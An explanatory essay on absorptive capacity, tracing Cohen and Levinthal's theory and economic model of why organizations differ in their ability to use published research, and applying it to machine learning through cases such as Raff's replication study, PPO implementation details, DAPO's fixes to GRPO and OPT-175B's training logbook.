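# Absorptive capacity and which organizations can use published machine learning research

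## What is absorptive capacity, and why does it cost anything to use a free paper?

Absorptive capacity is an organization's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. Economists and management scholars use the idea to explain why some firms benefit much more than others from reading the same scientific literature. Machine learning is a good field for studying this problem because so much of its research is free. Anyone with an internet connection can download a paper that describes a new way to train a model, but far fewer people can use it.

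### The older view: knowledge as a public good

The idea of absorptive capacity began as a reply to Arrow (1962). In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, he treated invention as the production of information and thought a competitive market would produce too little of it, because information is so cheap to pass on. Somebody has to pay for the experiments, but a single buyer can then reproduce the result at little or no cost and so break the seller's monopoly. To maximize welfare, a new production method should therefore be free to everyone, apart from the cost of transmitting it. But a free result earns nothing for whoever paid for the research, so private firms will do too little research, especially basic research, whose output serves only as an input to further research.

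Economists now describe this by calling knowledge a public good, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves just as much for others and that its owner struggles to keep others from using it. Arrow did not use the phrase, but Aghion and Jaravel (2015) trace the view to him in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. A related term is knowledge spillover, a benefit that the knowledge one organization produces gives to others who did not pay for it. In the traditional view, spillovers discourage research because rivals collect part of the return.

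When Arrow put the cost of information near zero, he meant the cost of transmitting it. He noted that an entrepreneur picks up knowledge of his own field automatically, while outsiders get it only with special effort. But he also wrote that making information freely available ensures its best use, which is true only if everyone who receives it can use it.

### The reply, and the three parts of the definition

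In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends mostly on prior related knowledge, which ranges from basic skills and a shared vocabulary to familiarity with the latest work in a field. Firms build this knowledge largely as a by-product of their own research and development (R&D), and to some extent through manufacturing experience and technical training. So even when a paper is free, an organization's ability to use it depends mostly on years of related work it has already paid for.

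A hypothetical example illustrates the three parts. A company sells automatic transcription of phone calls, and a university group publishes a method for running neural networks with less precise arithmetic, which takes less computation.

The company first has to recognize the value of the paper. Suppose the experiments all concern image classifiers. An engineer who knows where the company's computing money goes may see that the method should also work for speech, while a manager who reads the same abstract may think it is relevant only to images. Next the team has to assimilate the method by working out why it does so little harm to accuracy, which parts of a network tolerate the rounding, and whether the result is likely to hold up on noisy phone lines. Finally the company has to apply the method by rewriting the software that serves customers, testing it and releasing it. Even a team that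 understands the method well can't reduce the company's computing costs if it has no authority to change the live system.

Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity*, treat the three parts as separate capabilities and compare the 1990 definition with one that the same two economists had published a year earlier. The first part of the 1989 definition required a firm only to "identify" outside knowledge, while the 1990 version required it to recognize the value of that knowledge. The later wording is more demanding, since a company can know that a paper exists and still misjudge it. The restriction to commercial ends has turned out to matter less. Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues (2008), in *Absorptive Capacity*, applied the concept to a British hospital trust as well as to two companies, and it works equally well for a university or a government laboratory.

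### Learning attaches new ideas to old ones

Cohen and Levinthal drew on psychology to explain why prior knowledge matters. People store new information by linking it to concepts already in memory, so a person whose concepts are more numerous, better organized and better connected has more to link it to. For example, hearing a word many times does little by itself if the listener doesn't already have the concept it names. Similarly, a machine learning paper might mention only briefly that the researchers used gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update to a model during training. A practitioner can connect this to training runs that became unstable without it, while a reader without that experience learns only the term.

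They also cite a 1984 experiment in which John Anderson and two colleagues compared students learning Lisp as their first programming language with students who already knew Pascal. The Pascal students learned Lisp much more effectively, partly because they better understood what programming concepts mean. Perhaps they had learned how to learn, but the psychologist William Estes suggested that experienced learners in such studies may be no better at learning and may simply have less left to learn.

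A reader needs more than a brief acquaintance with the earlier material. Harry Harlow's work on learning suggested that if people stop practising one kind of problem before they have reliably mastered it, little of what they learned helps with the next kind. A varied background also helps when nobody can tell which field the next useful result will come from, because it raises the odds that the result will connect with something the reader knows.

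All of this evidence is about individuals. Extending it from students learning Lisp to companies learning from journals is an argument by analogy, and companies may not learn the way individual students do.

### Why a firm's capacity differs from the sum of its staff's

Cohen and Levinthal noted that a firm has to exploit knowledge as well as acquire it. The people who exploit it may work several departments away from the people who read the paper, so a firm's absorptive capacity depends heavily on how knowledge moves inside the organization.

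One common arrangement is the gatekeeper, a member of staff who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. Gatekeepers are most useful when the outside work is far from what the rest of the group does every day. But their colleagues need enough background to understand the explanations. If the transcription company employs one scientist who reads everything, and engineers who have never trained a model, the engineers will learn little from her. Relying on one person is also risky when a field moves fast and unpredictably, because nobody knows in advance which part of the firm a new result will suit, and a single gatekeeper may send it to the wrong people or to no one. In those conditions, they argued, a firm does better to expose a broad range of its people to outside work.

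Colleagues also need a shared language, but this has a drawback. People with the same training and jargon communicate efficiently with one another but find it harder to draw on anyone else's knowledge. At the extreme, the group develops not-invented-here syndrome, the habit of resisting ideas because they come from outside. Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen found that project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together. On this account, a group works best when its members share enough knowledge to understand each other but differ enough that somebody can use an unexpected result. It also helps if people know who knows what. Japanese firms partly achieved this by rotating research staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years at a time.

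Later researchers mostly neglected this part of the theory. *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity* (Volberda, Foss and Lyles, 2009) reviewed the literature and found that it had concentrated on tangible results and paid relatively little attention to organizational design. The review named structure, reward systems and personnel policies as likely causes of absorptive capacity that few people had studied.

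### Codified and tacit knowledge

A paper contains only part of what its authors know. Codified knowledge is written down in papers, code or manuals. Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners have not written down, and newcomers usually get it by doing the work or from other people. Cohen and Levinthal, following the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, held that the less explicit and codified knowledge is, the harder it is to assimilate.

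Writing knowledge down takes effort, and someone has to think it worthwhile. In Bessen's model in *The Two Faces of Innovation*, codifying technical knowledge makes it easier to communicate, but this is worth the effort only once the technology has developed far enough. If that is right, the share of knowledge that is unwritten should be largest in young technologies, where outsiders are also most eager to catch up.

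Other features of a result can also make it harder to use. Cohen and Levinthal list its complexity, its distance from the firm's concerns (basic university research is further away than advice from an equipment supplier), how much the field's findings build on earlier ones, and how fast the field moves, since a faster field takes a larger staff to follow. Machine learning moves fast, and its findings build heavily on earlier work. An innovation that comes fully built into equipment should spread faster than one that demands expertise from its users, because the maker has already done the work of absorbing it, whereas a research paper leaves most of that work to the reader.

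People at the receiving firm also have tacit knowledge, since much of what they know about how their company works is unwritten. This is one reason the two economists doubted that a firm could simply hire the capacity it lacked.

In Cohen and Levinthal's account, a firm cannot take in its rivals' findings passively, and how much it gains from them depends on the research it has done itself. This differs from the older view of spillovers, in which a published result benefits everyone within reach. Their account would explain why companies pay for basic research whose findings mostly become public, since the work gives them the background to exploit other people's discoveries or to follow quickly when a competitor makes a major advance. In their economic model of this idea, spillovers can even raise research spending.

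### Lockout

If knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, early differences between firms can grow. Cohen and Levinthal called the extreme case lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to absorb new results from that field, however valuable they become.

Suppose the transcription company disbands its research team in the first year and buys a speech model from a supplier. Over the next few years, researchers elsewhere publish a series of modest improvements. A specialist could tell from these where the technology is heading, but the company has no specialists left, so its estimate of the field's promise stays where it was when the team left. Because that estimate makes spending money on the field look wasteful, the company spends none.

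Because the company didn't invest early, catching up becomes more expensive. Later work builds on earlier work, so people who missed the earlier work have more to learn before they reach a given level of expertise. Eventually a competitor releases something so good that even non-experts can see its value. The company now knows what it missed, but it would have to spend much more to catch up than it would have spent at the start, and it may sensibly decide not to try.

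The firm knows too little to notice the opportunity, and even if it does notice, it may have too much catching up to do to get in. Both can happen without anyone behaving foolishly. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that some apparent cases of not-invented-here are really lockout, and look pathological only in retrospect. They also pointed out that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to judge what absorptive capacity is worth, so the organizations that lack it most are badly placed to know that they lack it.

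Their historical example is the calculator industry, where the change from electromechanical to electronic machines drove out a number of firms. The example is consistent with lockout, but firms leave industries for many reasons, including shortage of capital, and the statistical test in the 1990 article concerns research spending, not lockout. Lockout is best treated as a well-argued possibility. How often it happens in a field where papers, code and sometimes whole trained models are free is an empirical question.

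### Later versions, and the complaint that the concept is vague

*Absorptive capacity* (Zahra and George, 2002), the best-known revision of the concept, separates a firm's potential capacity from its realized capacity. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire and assimilate outside knowledge, and realized capacity is the ability to transform and exploit it. A firm can have plenty of potential capacity but little realized capacity.

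Easterby-Smith and colleagues saw something similar at an internet company of about 200 people that was buying struggling competitors. The fifth company it bought had a better way of managing existing customers. The training manager wanted to adopt it, but the sales manager wanted to keep relying on direct sales to win new customers. The company understood the new methods but adopted them only after senior management backed the training manager. The sales manager left. The researchers concluded that the theory of absorptive capacity should account for power inside the organization, which Cohen and Levinthal had said little about.

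By then the term was widely used, and it was not clear that people meant the same thing by it. Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006), in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, examined 289 papers from 14 journals and argued that researchers had reified the concept. In Giudici and Reinmoeller's (2012) account of this argument, in *Dynamic capabilities in the dock*, people reify a concept when they stop stating its assumptions and use it as an all-purpose answer to more and more problems. According to Easterby-Smith and colleagues, only 64 of the 289 papers discussed absorptive capacity fully, and only four made a significant attempt to extend it. Most of the rest cited the 1990 article in passing.

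The vagueness invites circular explanations, in which whether a firm used a new result becomes the evidence for whether it had the capacity to use it. Some measures are nearly circular too. Volberda and colleagues describe a study of drug companies that measured absorptive capacity by patents, new products and reputation, all of which could result from having absorbed knowledge well. R&D spending, a common substitute, avoids this problem, but it measures what a firm has paid and is weak evidence of what its people can do, or in which field.

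A usable measure would have to assess firms' skills before the new knowledge appears and then predict which firms will use it. It would have to be specific to a field, since expertise in databases may help little with a paper on reinforcement learning. Ideally, it would also separate recognition, assimilation and application, so that a failure could be traced to one of them. This may be possible, since Volberda and colleagues report a 2001 study that measured the three separately and found that the first two affected how much knowledge a firm acquired, while the third was directly linked to its performance.

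The organizations best able to use a published machine learning result may also be the ones that least needed it published. Cohen and Levinthal thought that absorbing knowledge and creating it draw on much the same preparation. An organization that can use a paper the week it appears may therefore have been close to the result already, while one that could never have found the result may get nothing from reading the paper. Publication matters most to the organizations in between, but we can't tell from the theory alone how many of those there are.

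## How does the economic model work, and how was it tested?

The two economists behind absorptive capacity built a mathematical model of it before they wrote about how organizations learn. In the model, research produces new findings and also makes a firm better at using findings from elsewhere. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) works out how much research a profit-seeking firm would do if both were true, then checks whether research budgets in American manufacturing matched the model's predictions.

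### The equation

Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates the equation at the center of the model:

z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

- z is the new knowledge that the firm gains in one period.
- M is the firm's own investment in research.
- ΣMⱼ is the research investment of all its rivals, added together.
- θ is the share of the rivals' research that spills over, from 0 (they keep everything to themselves) to 1 (everything becomes public).
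- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as the work of university and government laboratories.
- γ is absorptive capacity, the fraction of outside knowledge that the firm can assimilate and exploit, also from 0 to 1.

The part in brackets is the pool of outside knowledge. A machine learning paper from a university adds to T, and a paper from a competing company adds to the rivals' spillovers. The firm gets only the fraction γ of what either paper adds. If γ = 0, the firm learns only through its own research.

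In the 1989 model, the share of outside knowledge a firm can use, γ, depends on the firm's own research and on how difficult that knowledge is to learn. The older view of knowledge as a public good implies that γ is 1 for every firm. More research raises γ, though each extra dollar raises it by less than the one before. When outside knowledge is harder to learn, γ is lower but more sensitive to the firm's own research. Research spending therefore adds to a firm's knowledge both directly and by raising γ.

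The equation leaves out some things that matter for published research. Dreyfus notes that it assumes outside knowledge reaches the firm without any search, and adds a cost of finding that knowledge through activities such as going to trade meetings, reading product literature and taking products apart. In Dreyfus's version, search and research each raise the return on the other, and a firm that doesn't search gets nothing from its rivals, however capable its staff are. The equation also assumes that outside knowledge never overlaps with the firm's own. A firm that had already found a result would gain as much from reading about it as a firm that hadn't, so the model can't show whether a paper's content was new to its readers.

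### An illustration with two firms

A made-up formula for γ makes the mechanism easier to see. Let m be a firm's expertise and b the difficulty of the field, both between 0 and 1, and let

γ = 1 − b(1 − m)

This is an illustration, not Cohen and Levinthal's own function. It is simpler than their model in that each step in expertise raises γ by the same amount.

Suppose the pool contains 100 published results. An expert firm has m = 0.9 and a novice firm has m = 0.1. In a hard field, with b = 0.9, the novice's γ is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the novice firm absorbs 19 of the 100 results.

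| | Expert firm (m = 0.9) | Novice firm (m = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy field (b = 0.2): results absorbed out of 100 | 98 | 82 |
| Easy field: gain from one more published result | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Hard field (b = 0.9): results absorbed out of 100 | 91 | 19 |
| Hard field: gain from one more published result | 0.91 | 0.19 |

In the easy field, the novice does almost as well as the expert. In the hard field, the expert gets 7 fewer results than in the easy one, and the novice gets 63 fewer.

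A gain of 0.19 could mean either that the novice understands about a fifth of each paper or that it can use about one new paper in five and gets nothing from the rest. If researchers in the hard field publish another 50 results, the expert absorbs 45.5 of them and the novice 9.5. Both are better off, but the expert's lead grows from 72 results to 108. So a rule that gives everyone the same papers can still widen the gap between firms.

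By the same arithmetic, an organization gains most from added expertise where learning is hard and there is a lot to learn. If the novice raises m from 0.1 to 0.2, it absorbs 2 more results in the easy field and 9 more in the hard one. If the pool doubles to 200, those gains double to 4 and 18.

### Why leaks can increase research

In the 1989 model, spillovers encourage research as well as discourage it, whereas in the traditional view they only discourage it. When more of rivals' research leaks out, the pool of outside knowledge grows, and a firm that wants to use it has more reason to build absorptive capacity by doing its own research.

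The equation shows what determines which of the two effects is larger. If γ′ is the rise in the firm's γ from one extra dollar of its research, that dollar brings the firm 1 + γ′(θΣMⱼ + T) units of knowledge. It also gives each rival γθ units, where γ is the rival's own, which reduces the firm's profit.

Now let θ rise a little, and suppose for simplicity that all firms are identical. Call the profit from one more unit of the firm's own knowledge v, and the profit it loses when one rival gains a unit h. For each rival, the rise in θ adds vγ′M to the payoff from the extra dollar, because there is more to absorb, and takes away hγ, because more of the firm's own work leaks. Spillovers therefore encourage research when

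Mγ′/γ > h/v

The left side is the percentage by which γ rises when the firm does 1 percent more research. The right side is the harm to the firm from a rival's gain, relative to the benefit from its own gain.

If expertise rises in proportion to research and m = 0.5 for every firm, then with the illustrative formula, the left side is about 0.11 in the easy field and 0.82 in the hard one. Spillovers therefore encourage research in the easy field only if a rival's gain costs the firm less than about 11 percent of what an equal gain of its own is worth. In the hard field, the limit is about 82 percent.

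This condition holds v and h fixed, which makes the result look stronger than it is. In the model, knowledge raises earnings at a diminishing rate, so a firm that already gets a lot from outside gains less from additional knowledge, and this brings research back down. The model also assumes that firms are identical, which keeps the algebra manageable but limits the prediction to how much research an industry does, rather than which firm in it benefits from a given paper.

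Spillovers discourage research when anyone can use a finding without special expertise, because γ′ is then zero and only the traditional disincentive remains. Spillovers also tend to discourage research when firms are such close rivals that one firm's progress comes largely at another's expense. Cohen and Levinthal expected this harm to be smaller in markets that are more competitive or where a price cut brings in many new buyers.

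Even where spillovers raise research, firms may still do too little of it. Aghion and Jaravel point out that the increase is relative to a world without spillovers. The gap between what firms choose and what would be best for society remains.

### The test

Cohen and Levinthal couldn't observe γ, so they looked at research spending. If research builds absorptive capacity, firms should do more of it where learning is more rewarding. Their model predicted that an increase in useful outside knowledge would raise research spending more when that knowledge is hard to learn.

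Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on 1,719 business units belonging to 318 firms in 151 lines of business (roughly, industries). They used company-financed research spending as a percentage of sales for 1975 to 1977, from data the US Federal Trade Commission had collected on the units. Their data on knowledge came from a survey of research managers by Richard Levin and colleagues. The managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven sciences were to technical progress in their line of business and how important various outside sources of knowledge were.

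Cohen and Levinthal took a high rating to mean that a science produced a lot of knowledge the industry could use. They had no measure of how hard that knowledge was to learn, so they used the type of science as a proxy. They classed biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics as basic sciences. The applied sciences were agricultural science, applied mathematics and operations research, computer science, geology, materials science, medical science and metallurgy. They reasoned that applied work is usually closer to a firm's own problems, so a firm needs less research of its own to use it.

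The results fitted the prediction. The estimated coefficient was 0.189 for the basic sciences as a group and −0.080 for the applied sciences. For a unit with $100 million in sales, one extra point on the rating of a basic science was associated with about $189,000 more research spending a year, and one extra point on the rating of an applied science with about $80,000 less. The two coefficients differed at the 1 percent significance level under all three statistical methods, one of which allowed for the many units that did no research.

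The theory is about the difference between the two numbers, so the negative sign on applied science does not contradict it. A firm that can easily absorb outside knowledge may need less research of its own.

Computer science, which Cohen and Levinthal had classed as an applied science, was the exception. When they estimated each science separately, its coefficient was about as large as those of some basic sciences. They suggested that this was because computer science had advanced quickly over the previous two decades, and a fast-moving field takes more research to keep up with. The explanation fits their theory, which already treated pace as one source of difficulty. But they offered it after seeing the result, and they had no measure of pace to check whether other fast-moving sciences behaved the same way. The result is therefore suggestive at best for machine learning, a fast-moving branch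 of computer science.

They ran a similar comparison on outside sources of knowledge, and expected the source furthest from a firm's immediate needs to require the most research. The coefficients came out in the expected order: universities, government laboratories, materials suppliers, equipment suppliers. But they reported no significant difference between universities and government laboratories. The coefficients for government laboratories and materials suppliers differed significantly under two of the three methods, and those for materials suppliers and equipment suppliers differed significantly under the third.

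### Did spillovers raise research?

The more surprising prediction was harder to test, because Cohen and Levinthal had no direct measure of spillovers either. The managers had also rated six methods of protecting the advantage from an innovation, including patents, secrecy and a head start on competitors. For each industry, Cohen and Levinthal took the rating of the most effective method and treated a high rating as a sign of low spillovers.

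This measures how well profits are protected more than how well knowledge is protected. A company that publishes its method after a long and profitable head start would score as well protected, even though anyone can read the method. That fits Cohen and Levinthal's definition, which counts leaked knowledge as a spillover only if it still has commercial value, but it makes their results a poor guide to the effects of publishing itself.

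Better protection was associated with a larger increase in research in industries that relied mainly on applied science than in those that relied mainly on basic science. This is consistent with the model's prediction that spillovers discourage research more where learning is easier. Protection also mattered more in industries where a few firms made most of the sales, which fits the idea that leaks do the most harm between close rivals. Customers' sensitivity to price also had the predicted effect, but it was significant under only one method.

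These results could mean only that spillovers discourage research less in some industries than in others. To see whether spillovers ever raise research overall, Cohen and Levinthal ran separate regressions for the four broad industry groups with enough data: food processing, chemicals, machinery and electrical equipment. In chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending rose with spillovers. The estimates from the method that included units with no research were also positive but fell just short of significance at the 5 percent level. Because each group had so few lines of business, they had to use a simpler equation, and they did not regard these regressions as a direct test of the model.

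### Problems with the inference

The data compare industries over a single period, so they can't show what happens when an industry's knowledge becomes harder to learn or its firms start to leak more of what they know. The industries that rely on physics and chemistry may do more research for reasons unrelated to learning, perhaps because a given advance is worth more to them. Cohen and Levinthal observed that an advance in knowledge is likely to improve semiconductors much more than steel. They controlled for growth in demand, customers' sensitivity to price and income, and the age of an industry's plant, but these are rough proxies for how profitable research is.

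The causation may also run in the other direction. A laboratory that employs many chemists is likely to rate chemistry as relevant, and an industry that does a lot of research has more findings that can leak out.

The sample is also effectively smaller than its 1,719 units, because Cohen and Levinthal gave every unit in a line of business the same average ratings. The relevance of physics, for example, takes at most 151 different values. If units in the same industry share other influences that nobody measured, the estimates will seem more precise than they are.

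The regressions show that research budgets vary roughly as one would expect if firms did research in order to learn. The largest gap is that they don't measure whether firms that spent more went on to use more outside findings, or used them sooner. A stronger test would sort firms by their skills and use separate data to see which ones gained from other people's research.

Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, consider a 1998 study by Katharine Wakelin perhaps the most persuasive of the later evidence. Wakelin used one data set to divide exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, and another to measure spillovers. The innovators' exports responded more strongly to spillovers. The study still doesn't record who used which finding, but it does measure skill separately from outside knowledge.

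### Later changes to the theory

The original mathematics was also incomplete. Firms in the model react to each other's research, but Cohen and Levinthal solved only for the first-order effects, as Grünfeld (2001) notes in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*. They referred readers to computer simulations for the full set of reactions.

Grünfeld worked through a complete version with two firms that first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. In this version, absorptive capacity can also discourage research. As one firm becomes better at learning, more of its rival's research helps it, so the rival has a reason to do less, which leaves less to learn. The need to build absorptive capacity therefore raises research only if the market is small or research does little to improve learning. Otherwise both firms cut back. The result depends on particular assumptions about demand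 and costs, but it shows that Cohen and Levinthal's conclusion doesn't hold in general.

Leahy and Neary used a more general model that allows many firms and competition over either price or output. They objected to two assumptions in the 1989 model. The first is that the fraction of outside knowledge a firm absorbs depends on its own research but not on its rivals' research. The second is that a firm's own research always becomes more valuable as learning gets harder. This is reasonable only up to a point, because no amount of research will help a firm absorb knowledge that is impossible to absorb. The illustrative formula above has the same flaw, because a firm with m = 0.9 still absorbs 90 results out of 100 at maximum difficulty.

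In their version, as outside knowledge gets harder to absorb, the payoff to a firm's own research first rises and then falls. Research helps the firm learn only between the two extremes, because at zero difficulty it absorbs everything without trying, and at maximum difficulty it absorbs nothing whatever it does. The 1989 regressions are compatible with this if basic science is hard for firms to use but not close to impossible.

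They also measured how much a firm gains from a dollar of a rival's research compared with a dollar of its own, and called this the effective spillover. When absorption takes effort, the effective spillover is always lower or unchanged, because the firm misses some of the rival's work, while its own research also helps it learn. In one of the functional forms they discuss, there are two equal firms whose findings would be fully shared if absorption were effortless. At a difficulty of 0.5, a dollar of the firm's own research is worth 25 percent more than its direct effect on costs, and a dollar of the rival's research is worth only a fifth as much as a dollar of the firm's own.

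Difficult absorption weakens a common argument for research joint ventures, in which competitors set their research budgets together. The argument is that firms invest too little in research when rivals will benefit from it, and that a joint budget corrects this. But cooperation can also soften competition and reduce output. In the standard two-firm model with effortless absorption, a joint venture benefits society when more than half of each firm's research spills over. As absorption gets harder, less of the research is useful to the partner, so there is less underinvestment to correct. Leahy and Neary show that beyond some level of difficulty, society is better off without the joint venture, even if its members would share everything they know.

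The model supports openness more strongly for research from outside the industry. Firms still need research of their own to use it, but in every case the model covers, a larger supply raises welfare before counting the cost of producing it. A larger supply also makes each firm less dependent on its rivals' findings. Firms then have less reason to hold back their own research for fear of helping a competitor, which gives governments an extra reason to pay for public research.

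## What does an organization need besides the paper to make a machine learning result work?

The economic model represents everything that makes outside knowledge hard to use as a single number. In *The TEA Set*, the British sociologist Collins (1974) examined those difficulties in one case, a gas laser called the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970, and by the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

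Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser using only written sources, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded learned by visiting or phoning people who had a working laser, or by having someone move between laboratories.

Part of the reason was that some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article shows you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The builders also didn't know which details mattered. For one version, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossible. Two others built working lasers with cruder electrodes, one by filing the shapes roughly from templates and the other,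 an American laboratory, by using lengths of aluminum banister rail.

This was a small study of one device, and Collins didn't claim that reading is never enough. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but one American laboratory that tried to follow it still began by phoning the authors.

Machine learning papers can leave out necessary details for the same two reasons: authors hold them back or don't know which ones matter. For example, suppose the transcription company wants a model that reads the transcript of a customer's call and works out what the customer owes. The method it needs is in the 2025 report on R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason through problems before answering.

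### Noticing the paper and judging the gain

In R1's training method, a model writes several answers to a question, a program marks them against the known answer, and training makes the better answers more likely. The best-known results are in competition mathematics. Somebody at the company has to see that a phone bill, like a math problem, has an answer that a program can check. This takes reading broadly and knowing the company's problems well. If nobody makes the connection, nothing visibly goes wrong, so there is little evidence on how often organizations fail at this step. Experts can miss the value of a result. A journal rejected the first article on the TEA laser because a referee found it not particularly interesting, and most British scientists first heard of the device from a short note in *New Scientist*.

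Next, the company has to judge whether the reported gain is real, which takes skill in designing experiments. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains notes from a workshop where Zachary Nado of Google discussed new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Papers proposing new optimizers often contradict one another's benchmarks, because researchers want to show that their own method wins and the result depends on how carefully they tune each competitor. In a poll at the workshop, the overwhelming majority of respondents said they used Adam by default, an optimizer then more than seven years old. A team that stays with Adam avoids switching to an optimizer because of a false gain, but it also misses any real improvements.

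A real gain can also come from something other than the idea in a paper's title. R1's method descends from PPO (proximal policy optimization), a 2017 algorithm for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. PPO "clips" each update, limiting how far it can change the model's behavior, and researchers widely credited clipping for PPO's advantage over an earlier algorithm, TRPO. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared the standard PPO code with the PPO paper and found nine changes besides clipping that the paper omitted or barely described, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually reducing the learning rate (the size of each update).

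They then trained both algorithms with and without such details on three simulated robot tasks, using at least 80 training runs for each estimate. The table gives the average reward.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

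On Hopper, the details raised PPO's score by 17 percent and TRPO's by 21 percent. Switching from TRPO to PPO raised it by only 5 percent without the details and 2 percent with them. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beat PPO. On all three tasks, PPO with the details but no clipping beat PPO with clipping but no details. So a team that implemented the paper faithfully would have got the clipping but missed most of the benefit. The experiments don't show that the same nine details matter for language models.

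### Reimplementing it

Turning a published method into working code takes programming skill and enough background knowledge to fill the gaps in the description. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reports that between 2012 and 2017 he tried to implement the methods in 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted a paper as replicated if his code confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5 percent.

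Raff didn't record why the others failed, but he recalled four common causes: ambiguous notation, missing steps, equations whose derivatives readers had to work out, and missing hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose before training). When hyperparameters were missing, his code seemed to match the paper but gave different results. He rarely suspected that the published results were false.

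Papers that listed their hyperparameters were more likely to replicate, and papers with more equations per page were less likely to. Papers with released code were no more likely to replicate than the rest, but Raff didn't use the code, so this suggests only that authors who share code don't write noticeably more complete papers.

Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. When they replied, he replicated 22 of 26 papers, and when they didn't, 1 of 24. *Position* (2026), a paper on making machine learning research easier to verify, takes this to mean that replication rises to 85 percent when authors help. Raff was more cautious, because a reply may also have motivated him to keep trying. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers. He replicated 139 of the other 205 papers without contacting anyone, so the written record was enough much more often than it was for the laser. However,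 some of those 205 papers described well-known algorithms, for which he could also consult lecture notes.

The success rate is for a single expert, who had written a machine learning library and worked before AI systems could do much of the programming. He replicated none of the papers on Bayesian methods or fairness. This is what one would expect if absorptive capacity is specific to a field, though he warned against reading much into it because he wasn't an expert in every topic. If practice made each new paper easier, his success rate should have risen over the six years, but it didn't rise significantly. He had started with common algorithms, so the later papers may have been harder.

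More recent figures are scarce. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) describes replication with newly written code as highly understudied, probably because it takes so much labor. *Position* still uses Raff's study as its example.

### Tuning and debugging

Suppose the company now has code that runs. A well-equipped team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reached this stage with R1's method (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DAPO*). They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek had trained the same model to solve 47 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, but the team's first attempt reached 30 percent.

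They used an algorithm called GRPO. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and each gets a reward r of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The team added five fixes one after another.

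| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + let unlikely words gain probability faster | 38 |
| + penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| + give words in long and short answers equal weight | 42 |
| + replace questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

The team's last fix, which follows from the formula, was to keep drawing questions until the batch contained only those with both right and wrong answers. If all 16 answers to a question are right, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens more often as the model improves, so without the fix the useful part of each batch shrinks.

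The team's second fix was to raise the upper clipping limit, which GRPO inherited from PPO, from the usual 20 percent to 28 percent. Under the 20 percent limit, one update can raise a word's probability from 0.01 to at most 0.012, while a word at 0.9 faces no real limit. The model therefore settled too early on a narrow set of phrasings, and its answers to some questions became nearly identical.

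Neither change is hard to program, but it takes skill to discover that they are needed. The team did so by tracking measurements such as the length and variety of the answers. Failure at this stage is easy to miss because 30 percent is a large improvement from near zero. If DeepSeek hadn't published its score, the team might have thought 30 percent was the limit of the method.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the R1 report omitted critical details, since several other groups had also struggled to match its results. But the team's experiments can't show what DeepSeek did. The team also found that small differences in data and settings can grow during reinforcement learning, which may explain some of the gap. The gain the table lists for each fix may depend on the fixes already in place. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at the test, so they don't show how much results would vary if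 the team repeated the training.

### Scaling up

Some methods need hundreds or thousands of processors working together. Raff had access to a computing cluster, but he never replicated a paper that needed one. He suspected that the authors had left out too much about how they organized their clusters, or that the software for such work wasn't ready.

Meta published an unusually full record of this kind of work when it released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. The engineers on call kept a logbook, which Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, counts at 114 pages. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team trained the model on 992 graphics processors (GPUs). Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart by hand at least 35 times, and they took more than 100 machines out of service. Each time, they paused the run, tested for faulty machines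 and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Lockwood estimates that training ran for only 52 to 59 percent of the period.

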